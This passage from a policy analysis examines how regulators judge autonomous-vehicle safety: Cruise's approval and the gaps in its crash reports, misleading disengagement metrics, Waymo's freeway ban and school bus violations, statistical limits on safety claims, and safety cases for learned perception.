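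The same uncertainty applied to evidence in Cruise's favour. The CPUC said it was "encouraged by the safety record" because Cruise had reported only five collisions under its driverless deployment permit, none with injuries. It also wrote that no reported incident had caused bodily harm to passengers or the public. Yet an appendix to the same resolution reproduces Cruise's report of a driverless crash in June 2022, after which occupants of both vehicles received medical treatment. That crash may have fallen under a different permit, which would explain why the CPUC counted no injuries under the deployment permit, but not why it wrote that no reported incident had caused bodily harm.

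In its report of the June 2022 crash, Cruise wrote that its car "came to a stop before fully completing its turn". Cruise later recalled its software because the car had braked hard in the middle of that turn. A regulator who read only the crash report would not have learned that the software had made a mistake.

The CPUC approved the expansion by three votes to one on 10 August 2023, along with a similar request from Waymo. Genevieve Shiroma, who voted no, wanted to wait until 1 November so that the companies could explain how they would avoid interfering with emergency crews. Mission Local reports that Commissioner John Reynolds, who had worked as a lawyer for Cruise from 2019 to 2021, did not recuse himself. In the CPUC's press release (2023), Reynolds said that the data needed to compare automated vehicles with human drivers were not yet available. The CPUC had therefore approved wider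 service without establishing whether the cars were as safe as human drivers.

San Francisco asked the CPUC to put both approvals on hold, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). On 17 August, a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, and the next day the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet. Hull (2023) wrote that officials had "ordered" the cut, but the DMV used the word "requested" in its statement, quoted in Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet after collision*. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

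A smaller fleet has fewer crashes, but cutting the fleet did not change what a car would do after hitting someone. A refusal by the CPUC would not have kept Cruise's driverless cars off Market Street on 2 October, because the company could already offer free rides there. Only the DMV could take the cars off the road. When it suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, the CPUC authorisation lapsed automatically.

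### Measures that developers report about themselves

A developer owns the logs from its vehicles and usually decides which events to extract from them. Cruise submitted quarterly data to the CPUC but claimed confidentiality for parts of it, so cities received redacted versions. The CPUC found that Cruise had followed the correct procedure and postponed deciding what should be public. It dismissed the city's incident reports as "anecdotes", though the city had collected them partly because it could not see the company's figures. After the October crash, officials again depended on Cruise, which showed them its video without mentioning the dragging.

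California's annual reports on how often the ADS disengages during testing can mislead even when their figures are accurate. Many readers treated more miles per disengagement as a sign of better software.

Suppose a developer's software needs help once every 500 miles downtown and once every 10,000 miles on quiet suburban streets. The developer drives 100,000 miles in each of two years and does not change the software.

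| Year | Downtown miles | Suburban miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 105 | about 950 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 90,000 | 29 | about 3,450 |

The reported figure improves more than threefold because the cars drove on easier roads.

Instructions to operators can also distort disengagement counts. Suppose two companies each meet 100 doubtful situations, five of which will end in a crash unless the operator acts. The first tells its operators to take over whenever they are unsure, so it reports 100 disengagements and has no crashes. The second tells its operators to wait until they are certain. They take over 20 times but miss one of the five dangerous situations, so the company reports 20 disengagements and has one crash. Ranking the companies by disengagements would put the second ahead, despite its crash.

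To correct for this, a regulator would need the mileage on each type of road, the operators' instructions and a random sample of all takeovers in the raw logs, including any the company had decided not to count. It could then ask what would have happened if the operator had not acted, but the answer often comes from a simulator that the developer may also have built.

California's new reporting rules focus on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, according to Truck News' *California sets rules for testing, deployment of autonomous trucks*. Immobilisations are the easiest to check, because bus drivers and police officers see the stranded cars. A developer can lower its count of hard braking by making the software slower to brake, a weakness similar to that of disengagement counts.

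### Which reforms are in force

Since 2021, a NHTSA order has required companies to report crashes involving an ADS. An amended version that took effect on 16 June 2025 gives companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and no longer requires reports of minor crashes that cause less than $1,000 of property damage. More time might have helped Cruise's paralegal learn about the dragging, but Cruise's ten-day report also omitted it. Because of the new threshold, a fall in reported crashes after June 2025 is not by itself evidence of safer driving.

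Total crash counts are hard to interpret without mileage. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) cites a state dashboard listing 572 crashes involving automated vehicles in 2026 up to 19 November, 536 of them involving Waymo, but the article gives no mileage. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as its fleet grew, while its crash rate per million miles fell.

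California's April 2026 rules require more than crash reports. They require a safety case and impose several duties that people outside the company can observe. The table lists requirements described by Truck News, FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* and Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*, with an assessment of who could check them.

| Requirement | Who could check it |
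|---|---|
| A manufacturer must tell the DMV when police send it a notice of a moving violation | The officer who sent the notice |
| Remote staff must respond to emergency crews within 30 seconds | The crew making the call |
| Vehicles must leave an area within two minutes of an electronic order from local officials | Officials at the scene |
| Manufacturers must report immobilised vehicles | City staff, for the vehicles they encounter |
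| Manufacturers must report system failures and hard braking | Hardly anyone without access to the logs |
| Manufacturers must submit a safety case | DMV reviewers, using the manufacturer's evidence |

Some of these provisions took effect immediately, and others are phasing in. AutoSpies' *New California Law Allow Police To Ticket Robotaxi Companies For Traffic Violations* (2026) gives 1 July 2026 as the starting date for police notices, the same date as in the 2024 state law that created the notices. CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* (2026) reports that the Teamsters union sued in August 2026 over the provisions that let companies seek permits for driverless heavy trucks.

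The required test mileage is a weak safeguard against serious crashes. If a developer drives 50,000 miles without a given kind of crash, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate of such crashes is below about one per 17,000 miles. Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles by the time of the October crash. A regulator would have to examine the safety case, rather than count test miles, to find a rare fault like Cruise's. Covington explains that the DMV can evaluate safety cases and deny or revoke permits. Manufacturers must also seek permit modifications for certain technical and operational changes, which gives the department a chance to reassess when the software changes.

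The United States has no comparable federal permit. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require developers to prepare a safety case if enacted.

A draft UN regulation on automated driving would combine a safety case with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management system, tests by an approval authority, and reporting once vehicles are in use. A UN working party endorsed the draft in January 2026, and the full forum was due to vote on it in June. Countries would have six months after a successful vote to object under the treaty that governs such regulations, so the regulation was very unlikely to take effect before the end of 2026.

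Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in 2024, but the government does not expect to implement it fully until the second half of 2027. The act requires safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It makes it a crime for companies to give officials false safety information or withhold required information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. It also allows inspectors to investigate incidents themselves. These powers address two of the problems in the Cruise case, because officials would not have to rely on a company's account and the company would risk prosecution for leaving something out.

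### Waymo and the freeway construction zones

California soon had reason to restrict a much larger operator, Waymo, which began driverless freeway service in the state in November 2025. Starting in early April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones more than a dozen times in California and Arizona, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026). Waymo stopped using freeways in May. In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo recalls 3,871 Robotaxis after cars drove into active construction zones* (2026). Its cars returned to freeways in July.

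On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the DMV modified Waymo's deployment permit to bar its driverless cars from all California freeways (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

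The DMV has confirmed the ban, and its spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, said the department considered Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of repeated incursions into active construction zones (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, and temporarily stopped commercial freeway rides in its other markets too.

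The DMV also said the November incidents happened despite "a prior restriction" and corrective actions after similar incidents in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo had called its May pause voluntary. The published statements don't show whether the DMV meant that pause or a separate order, or whether it tested Waymo's changes before freeway service resumed.

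The incidents show that Waymo had not eliminated the problem, but they don't show how much its changes had helped. Waymo expanded its service in August, so its cars may have passed more construction zones and had more chances to enter one. Three cars that entered the same closure may have made the same mistake for the same reason, so they should not count as three independent failures. To judge the fix, the DMV would need to know how many closures Waymo's cars had handled correctly.

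California does not have to rely entirely on Waymo for that information. The state's transport department schedules work on its freeways, so officials could compare its closure records with the cars' location logs. If cars with a safety operator met 300 randomly chosen closures and entered none, the DMV could be 95% confident that the cars would enter fewer than about one in 100. To establish a rate below one in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 closures. Staged tests could add rare layouts, such as a closure where wind has blown over some cones.

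WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) quotes Koopman calling the DMV's freeway ban "more of a firm hand than we've seen before". The DMV's suspension of Cruise in 2023 was harsher, but the 2026 action was better matched to the fault. The new rules authorise targeted restrictions, so the department could bar Waymo from freeways while its cars continued on city streets. Koopman also pointed out that Waymo needs freeways for airport trips, which gives the company a strong commercial reason to fix the fault.

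The DMV will lift the restriction when Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. Waymo is again responsible for supplying the evidence, as a developer should be in a safety case. The officials' task is to choose some of the tests and check the results against records that Waymo does not control.

### Expertise, secrecy and delay

An agency may lack the specialists to review a developer's safety argument well. The CPUC branch that reviewed Cruise's plan is responsible for licensing passenger carriers, and it left technical questions to the DMV. A reviewer who cannot follow an argument about a trained network may approve a long document because it looks thorough, or reject a sound one because it is unfamiliar. One remedy is an expert group like the one the NTSB proposed for Arizona. An agency could also choose an independent assessor and charge the developer for the work, which would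 avoid the conflict of interest when a company hires its own reviewer.

Developers have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets such as software and training data, which could help a competitor. Detailed trip records could also reveal where customers are or expose passengers' movements. There is a much weaker reason to withhold the number of times a car blocked a street, since anyone nearby could see it. An agency can publish such counts and let an assessor examine the more sensitive records in confidence.

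If automated vehicles are safer than human drivers, delaying their approval also leads to more deaths. The CPUC received 39 responses supporting Cruise's request, several from groups representing blind and disabled people, who may gain most from a car that needs no driver. Shiroma's proposed delay would have done little harm by comparison, because Cruise could have kept offering free rides across the city in the meantime.

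The DMV could have regular access to logs without slowing a launch. If it could request the complete record of any trip, a company would not know which of its summaries officials would check, so it would have reason to make all of them accurate. Companies would also need to keep the data for a set period, because Cruise soon deleted its records of many stops.

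## Safer-than-human statistics and unacceptable individual behaviours

Complete logs would let a regulator count a fleet's crashes, but the count means little without a benchmark. In April 2023, Cruise compared its first million driverless miles with the record of human ride-hail drivers. It claimed 54% fewer collisions overall, 92% fewer in which its car was the primary contributor, and 73% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury.

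### Cruise's comparison

Cruise and GM had worked with university researchers on the human benchmark, which used 5.6 million miles of ride-hail driving in San Francisco. The human drivers and Cruise's cars therefore drove on similar streets, which made the comparison fairer than one with a national average.

However, one million miles is very little data for a claim about injuries. On the benchmark Waymo now uses, an average driver in San Francisco would have about 6.7 injury crashes in that distance. A 73% reduction would leave about two. If a fleet has two injury crashes in a million miles, a 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from 0.2 to 7.2 per million, so the fleet could be no safer than the average driver. The claim about primary contributors also depends on who assigns blame for the crashes.

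San Francisco had reached the opposite conclusion about Cruise's injury crashes from an equally inadequate sample. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a later comparison within the city by Chen and Shladover (2024). They found that driverless Cruise cars crashed more often per mile than Uber's human drivers and that Waymo's crashed less often, but considered the samples too small for a firm conclusion.

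Federal crash reports also cast doubt on Cruise's claim. In *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS preprint, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They could not calculate a rate for Cruise because they had mileage only for Waymo.

Their counts still allow a rough estimate of Cruise's driverless crash rate. They judged 159 crashes reportable, about two thirds of them in driverless operation. Waymo had 64 of the driverless crashes, which leaves about 42 for Cruise. Over roughly five million driverless miles, that is about eight per million, twice the human average of 4.06 that Smart Cities Dive reports for Waymo's four cities. This makes "54% fewer" hard to believe for crashes serious enough to report, but it doesn't prove that Cruise's cars were worse than local drivers, because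 Cruise drove mostly in San Francisco, where people also crash more often.

### Waymo's much stronger evidence

Waymo publishes its mileage and identifies the crash reports it uses, so outsiders can repeat its calculations. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The rates and reductions below come from Waymo. The counts are calculated from its figures, and the 95% intervals do not include uncertainty in the human benchmark.

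| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Crashes, actual and expected | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 and 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 and 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 and 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

These reductions are far too large to be due to chance. They are also close to the peer-reviewed results in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo's summary, that study found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

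To calculate its human benchmark, Waymo uses local police records, gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and leaves out freeways. It also assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, which raises the human injury rate by almost half. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's reduction would be 74%, so the finding of a reduction doesn't depend on the correction. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries.

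A more basic objection is that the human average includes drunk, distracted and exhausted drivers. In a headline, Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human safety bar "way too low". Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. A study of insurance claims with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million miles, partly answers the objection. Compared with people driving recent car models, Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for bodily injury. This comparison takes account of the better safety equipment in newer cars, but it does not exclude drunk drivers.

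The IIHS study is the best independent check. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. With 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, the 95% interval runs from roughly 60% to 76%. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also reports 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure. IIHS selected and classified the crashes itself, but it relied on Waymo for the mileage and the written accounts of the crashes.

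Results vary much more by city. The IIHS found a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The reduction in San Francisco may be smaller partly because the IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, whereas Waymo's cars drove in its denser parts.

Empty cars also complicate the comparison with human drivers. A Waymo taxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to injure, but a human-driven car always has at least a driver. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that someone was hurt in 66% of fairly severe crashes for human drivers and 28% for driverless cars, but 44% for driverless cars with people inside. Jang attributes about 42% of the apparent gap in severity to empty cars.

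Even if only half of Waymo's miles carried passengers, it would have about 1.3 injury crashes per million passenger-carrying miles, still 64% below the benchmark. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as injury crashes.

Waymo's averages also hide large differences between types of crash. Injury crashes at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. These 88 rear-end crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. In most of them, a human driver probably hit the Waymo car, since the IIHS found that Waymo's cars seldom ran into others.

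### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Waymo says it has not driven enough to make a statistical claim about deaths. A simple calculation called the rule of three shows how far a fleet would have to drive to make one.

If a fleet's true rate is *r* deaths per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is about e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. Driving *n* miles without a death therefore gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/*n*.

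*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the death rate for human driving in the United States at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. At a rate of 1.4, an automated fleet would need to drive 3 ÷ 0.000000014 = 214 million miles without a death to show that it is safer than human drivers. If one death occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the requirement rises to about 336 million miles.

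| Claim | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer deaths than human drivers | 214–273 million | 340–430 million |
| At most half as many | 430–545 million | 680–860 million |
| At least 80% fewer | 1.1–1.4 billion | 1.7–2.2 billion |

Waymo's 271 million miles would be about enough for the first row if there had been no deaths. However, its count of three crashes with serious injury or death combines the two, so it is unclear from that count whether anyone died. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets, because it includes rural roads and highways.

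The calculation assumes the true rate stays the same, but Waymo often changes its software. Its cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or nearly four million a week. At that pace, a single release would have to run for more than a year without a death to support even the first claim. Waymo introduced one release in August 2025 and replaced it about three months later.

A fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers will have about 82% fewer deaths only if the same share of its injury crashes is fatal. For example, if human drivers have 377 injury crashes and 1.3 deaths in 100 million miles, there is one death for every 290 injury crashes. A fleet with only 67 injury crashes over the same distance would also cause about 1.3 deaths if one in 50 were fatal. An ADS could have such a record if it avoided nearly all ordinary collisions but occasionally did something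 a person would not do, such as driving on with someone underneath the vehicle.

Waymo's data show no sign of this, and its serious injuries have fallen by more than its injuries overall. Waymo has also simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Both results are encouraging, but three serious crashes are too few to describe the fleet's worst failures, and simulating human mistakes cannot reveal mistakes that only software would make.

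### When the average improves and one behaviour gets worse

A dangerous behaviour can become more common without visibly affecting injury statistics. In the invented example below, a developer replaces its software, and the old and new versions each drive 100 million miles. One in 500 illegal passes of a stopped school bus injures a child.

| | Old release | New release |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes in other traffic | 100 | 70 |
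| Illegal passes of stopped school buses | 50 | 500 |
| Expected injuries to children from those passes | 0.1 | 1 |
| Expected injury crashes in total | 100.1 | 71 |

Total injury crashes fall by 29%, but the danger to children at school buses rises tenfold. Nobody could detect one extra injury among 71 in the crash data, and over 100 million miles the new release would have more than a one-in-three chance of injuring no children. But a count of school bus passes would clearly show the 450 extra ones.

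### Waymo and the school buses

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In September 2025, a Waymo taxi in Atlanta drove round such a bus while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week by then, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

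Waymo told the agency in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that it had traced the problem to a software release of 20 August. Its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus could determine that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

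Waymo noticed that its cars were passing school buses more often, and its engineers found the cause in October. It installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions.

That explanation does not cover every case. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations by 20 November. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* dates the first to August, but the new release did not reach most of the fleet until mid-September. Blad's (2026) *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025. Waymo's cars therefore probably had more than one fault that led them to pass school buses illegally, and the fix addressed the one its engineers had found.

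On 20 November, the Austin school district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The district said that five violations had occurred since Waymo told it on 5 November that updates were in place, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Those five violations are weak evidence against the fix, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November.

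A violation on 1 December is much stronger evidence. In Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* (2025), Austin's school police chief says the bus had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute before the taxi passed. Waymo refused to suspend service and said its updates had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. When CBS News asked about the inquiry for *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), the company cited its overall record, including a fivefold reduction in injury crashes.

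All 3,067 recalled vehicles already had the November software when Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, so the filing changed nothing in the cars. That month Waymo also spent four hours testing two of its cars with seven of the district's buses. Further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 and 14 January brought the district's total to 24. Children were visible in seven of the 22 videos recorded by the time The Independent published *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*.

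The violation on 12 January had a different cause. A remote assistant wrongly answered that the bus had no active signals. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the taxi was the first vehicle to stop, and four cars passed the bus before the assistant replied.

In this case the ADS had stopped correctly, and a human assistant's mistake set it moving. To prevent this, Waymo would have had to stop one wrong answer from releasing the car, for example by showing the assistant a close view of the stop arm and requiring a second person to confirm that the arm had folded away. Better prediction of the bus's behaviour could not have prevented the error. The NTSB opened an investigation on 23 January, the same day a Waymo taxi hit a child in Santa Monica, and has not yet determined a probable cause.

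Human drivers illegally pass Austin's stopped school buses far more often in total than Waymo's vehicles do. The school district issued more than 7,000 violations in the period when Waymo received 24. But district police calculated that about 98% of drivers who received one violation did not receive a second. If the ADS counts as a single driver, it is one of the worst in the city, though this comparison is harsh because the ADS drives as much as a great many people do. Testing Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers would require comparing violations per stopped bus encountered, and Waymo has not published its number of encounters in Austin.

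On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a remedy had worked. The agency found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

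NHTSA's finding does not establish that the cars became worse, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and the period after the fix was much longer. A fleet with 12 incidents in two months and 15 in the next ten would have had most of its incidents after the fix, even though its monthly rate had fallen by three quarters. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency keeps the total confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate the real change. The later incidents do establish that the November software did not eliminate the behaviour.

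Waymo's statement about citations is relevant too, because the cameras on all 519 of Austin's buses would probably have caught repeated violations. But the period includes the summer holidays, and a lack of citations in cities without such cameras is much weaker evidence. The company could strengthen the claim by publishing how many stopped buses its cars met after March, and how many they passed.

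### Whether a good average excuses a bad behaviour

One argument for deployment is that a fleet safer than human drivers prevents harm every day it drives. Waymo cites modelling by the research organisation RAND that found that deploying automated vehicles when they are only slightly safer than people prevents more harm than waiting for much better ones. By Waymo's figures, its cars have avoided 841 injury crashes. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, wants the technology judged over millions of miles and not by "a single viral video".

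On this view, the pause that Austin's schools wanted was not automatically the safe choice, because it could have led to more injuries. Suppose it had replaced 100,000 miles of Waymo driving a week with human driving for eight weeks. At the rates Waymo gives for Austin, that would mean about two more injury crashes, which Waymo would have had to weigh against a small chance of hitting a child beside a bus. The estimate is uncertain, because the IIHS found no advantage for Waymo over human drivers in Austin.

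The argument from a good average record is weaker when a company has other options. Waymo's record is a reason to keep its fleet running, but it does not justify keeping one bad behaviour. The company could have kept its cars off streets with scheduled bus stops at the relevant times and run the rest of its service during school hours. This would have protected the children and kept most of the benefit.

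A duty to obey the law does not depend on average safety. A driver with 30 years of safe driving still gets a ticket for passing a stopped school bus, and cannot offset it against crashes avoided elsewhere. Children step into the road because the law requires traffic to stop. If each driver or company decided when passing was safe enough, the rule would no longer protect them. A child cannot know whether a car will avoid them, even if Waymo's cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus, as the company stated in its recall report.

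There are good objections to treating every traffic offence by an automated car as intolerable. The car may have to cross a solid line to get round a crash, and drivers who ignore a rule thousands of times a year are poorly placed to demand perfection from a machine. These objections are weak for the rule about stopping for school buses, which is clear, takes a minute or so to obey, and protects young children.

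A third concern is fairness, since a fall in total injuries can leave particular people worse off. In the invented example, passengers and other drivers received nearly all the benefit, while the added risk fell on children at bus stops, who were not using the service. Someone who counts only total injuries would accept the new release, but someone who thinks each person is owed a justification would ask what the company could tell the child's parents. Saying that fewer adults were hurt elsewhere is a poor answer when the company could have achieved that benefit without the added risk.

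Waymo's actual record on pedestrian safety is better than the example's. Crashes that injure pedestrians fell by 93%, so pedestrians appear to share in the benefit. However, the published figures do not list children separately or show what happens near school buses.

The demand that a company tolerate no known, fixable hazard depends on what the company knows. Before October 2025, Waymo could say that it had not identified the fault, but afterwards each further violation resulted partly from its decision to keep driving near school buses. A rushed fix can also do harm, as when a change to prediction in the August release disrupted a feature that had worked acceptably. A company therefore needs time to test a repair, but it can restrict the affected driving in the meantime, as California later required on freeways.

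### What a safety case would have to claim

Waymo says its crash statistics do not establish that its cars are "safe enough" and leaves that question to its safety case. A safety case that addressed both kinds of argument would need a claim about average safety and separate claims about particular behaviours, and meeting one claim could not make up for failing another.

| Claim | What would defeat it |
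|---|---|
| The fleet injures fewer people per mile than a stated human benchmark | The upper confidence limit for its injury rate is above the benchmark |
| No group of road users faces more danger from the fleet than from human drivers | A higher rate for one group, such as children near school buses |
| The car stays stopped for a school bus until its signals are off | Violations above a set limit, whatever the total injury rate |
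| A new release makes no listed behaviour worse | A rise in any of them, even if total injuries fall |
| The company restricts the affected driving when a behaviour exceeds its limit | Cars keep driving in those conditions before a fix has passed its tests |

The third claim must cover the whole service, including remote assistants, because a child is in the same danger whether software or a person decides that the car may go. It also needs a limit above zero, because no amount of testing can prove that a car will never pass a stopped school bus. A company that promised "never" would either break its promise or have to stop driving. It could keep a promise to stay within a low limit, with a compulsory response, and outsiders could check that it did.

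Such a claim is also much quicker to test than one about deaths. As with freeway closures, about 3,000 representative encounters without a violation would support a limit of one violation per 1,000 encounters. Waymo's chief safety officer said in January 2026 that its cars safely handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". The company could collect the evidence within weeks of a new release, and a school district with cameras on its buses could check part of it.

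## Arguing that learned perception and prediction are safe

It is fairly easy to test whether a car stops for school buses when it should, because the law specifies when it must stop and anyone with a camera can count the violations. It is much harder to show that a car responds safely to people on the road, because that depends on trained networks that recognise people and predict where they will go.

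### Why a trained network is hard to argue for

Engineers normally check software against a specification, but no complete specification of "pedestrian" exists. It would have to cover a child in a costume, someone in a wheelchair and someone lying in the road, and state how each appears in lidar data when it rains. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a "semantic gap" between what people intend a component to do and the requirements they can write for it. Developers often rely on training data to convey the rest of the requirement, which works better for common events than for rare ones.

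Test results also apply only to the kind of data in the test. Suppose a network recognises all 3,000 pedestrians in a random sample. Its developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 pedestrians overall. But if only one pedestrian in 1,000 is pushing a bicycle across the road, the sample contains about three such people. If the network recognises all three, the developer can be 95% confident only that it misses no more than about 63% of people in that group.

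Retraining can make a model fail in situations it used to handle. If an old version fails 10 of 1,000 staged encounters and a new one fails eight, the new one looks better, but five of its failures may be in encounters that the old version passed. The developer therefore has to compare the versions case by case. Waymo's school bus problem began with a release that changed how its software predicted other road users' intentions.

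### What the networks learned and what engineers wrote

Learned components explain only part of the two crashes. The table separates them from design choices as far as the public evidence allows.

| Crash | Behaviour | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe | The pedestrian's label kept changing | A trained classifier |
| Tempe | The software discarded her earlier positions when the label changed | A design choice |
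| Tempe | The software gave pedestrians no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk | A design choice |
| Tempe | The ADS held back emergency braking for one second | A design choice |
| San Francisco | The ADS predicted, correctly, that the pedestrian would clear the taxi's lane | A trained predictor |
| San Francisco | The ADS did not consider that the Nissan might hit her | A design choice |
| San Francisco | The software lost track of her after the Nissan hit her | Unclear, perhaps both |
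| San Francisco | The taxi pulled over after a supposed side impact | A design choice |
| San Francisco | The software did not recognise her legs in the camera image | A gap in the training data |

A reviewer could have found the five design choices without understanding how the networks worked. The trained parts still mattered, because Uber's tracking rule caused harm only when the classifier changed its output.

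ISO 21448, the standard on functional insufficiencies, similarly separates incomplete specifications from limits of technical ability, according to *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024). Uber's missing crossing goal was an incomplete specification, while its unstable labels reflected a limit of technical ability. More training data might have steadied the labels, but it would not have supplied the missing goal.

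### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), divides driving scenarios into four areas. A scenario is hazardous if it causes hazardous behaviour in the system under review, so a crossing that Uber's software mishandled might not be hazardous for another company's.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: the developer has considered it and the system copes | Area 2: the developer knows that the system may behave dangerously |
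| **Unknown** | Area 4: nobody has considered it, but the system would cope | Area 3: nobody has considered it, and the system may behave dangerously |

According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024), a developer evaluates the scenarios in hazardous area 2 explicitly and changes the system until their risk is acceptable. For hazardous area 3, the developer has to search for new scenarios and use statistical testing to show that the remaining risk is low enough.

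Whether a scenario counts as known depends on how broadly the developer describes it. "A car hits someone and throws them into the next lane" is an ordinary entry for a hazard list, but few people would have listed the exact sequence of events in San Francisco, which Cruise staff called an "insane hypothetical", according to Koopman. Similarly, Uber knew that people crossed the road between junctions, even if nobody there had thought about the software changing its label for a person as she pushed a bicycle.

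Reichenbächer and colleagues also point out that a scenario and the condition that triggers a failure are generally not independent. Suppose a car hits a person once in a million miles, and its software loses track of one nearby pedestrian in 10,000. If these events were independent, the car would hit someone and lose track of them once in 10 billion miles. But collisions disrupt tracking. If the software loses track of half the people the car hits, both events happen together once in two million miles, 5,000 times as often.

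The standard does not give the number or frequency of hazardous scenarios. It suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023). One general statistical technique estimates the chance of meeting a new kind of event from the number of kinds that a fleet has met exactly once. If 20 of 100,000 recorded encounters with pedestrians are each the only example of their kind, the next encounter has about a one in 5,000 chance of being a new kind. A fleet with 10,000 encounters a day would then meet about two new kinds daily. Most would probably be harmless, but the estimate does not distinguish them from the dangerous ones.

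### From requirements to deployment

AMLAS is a method for building a safety case for a single learned component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to a pedestrian emergency-braking system and reports that the process produces 34 pieces of evidence.

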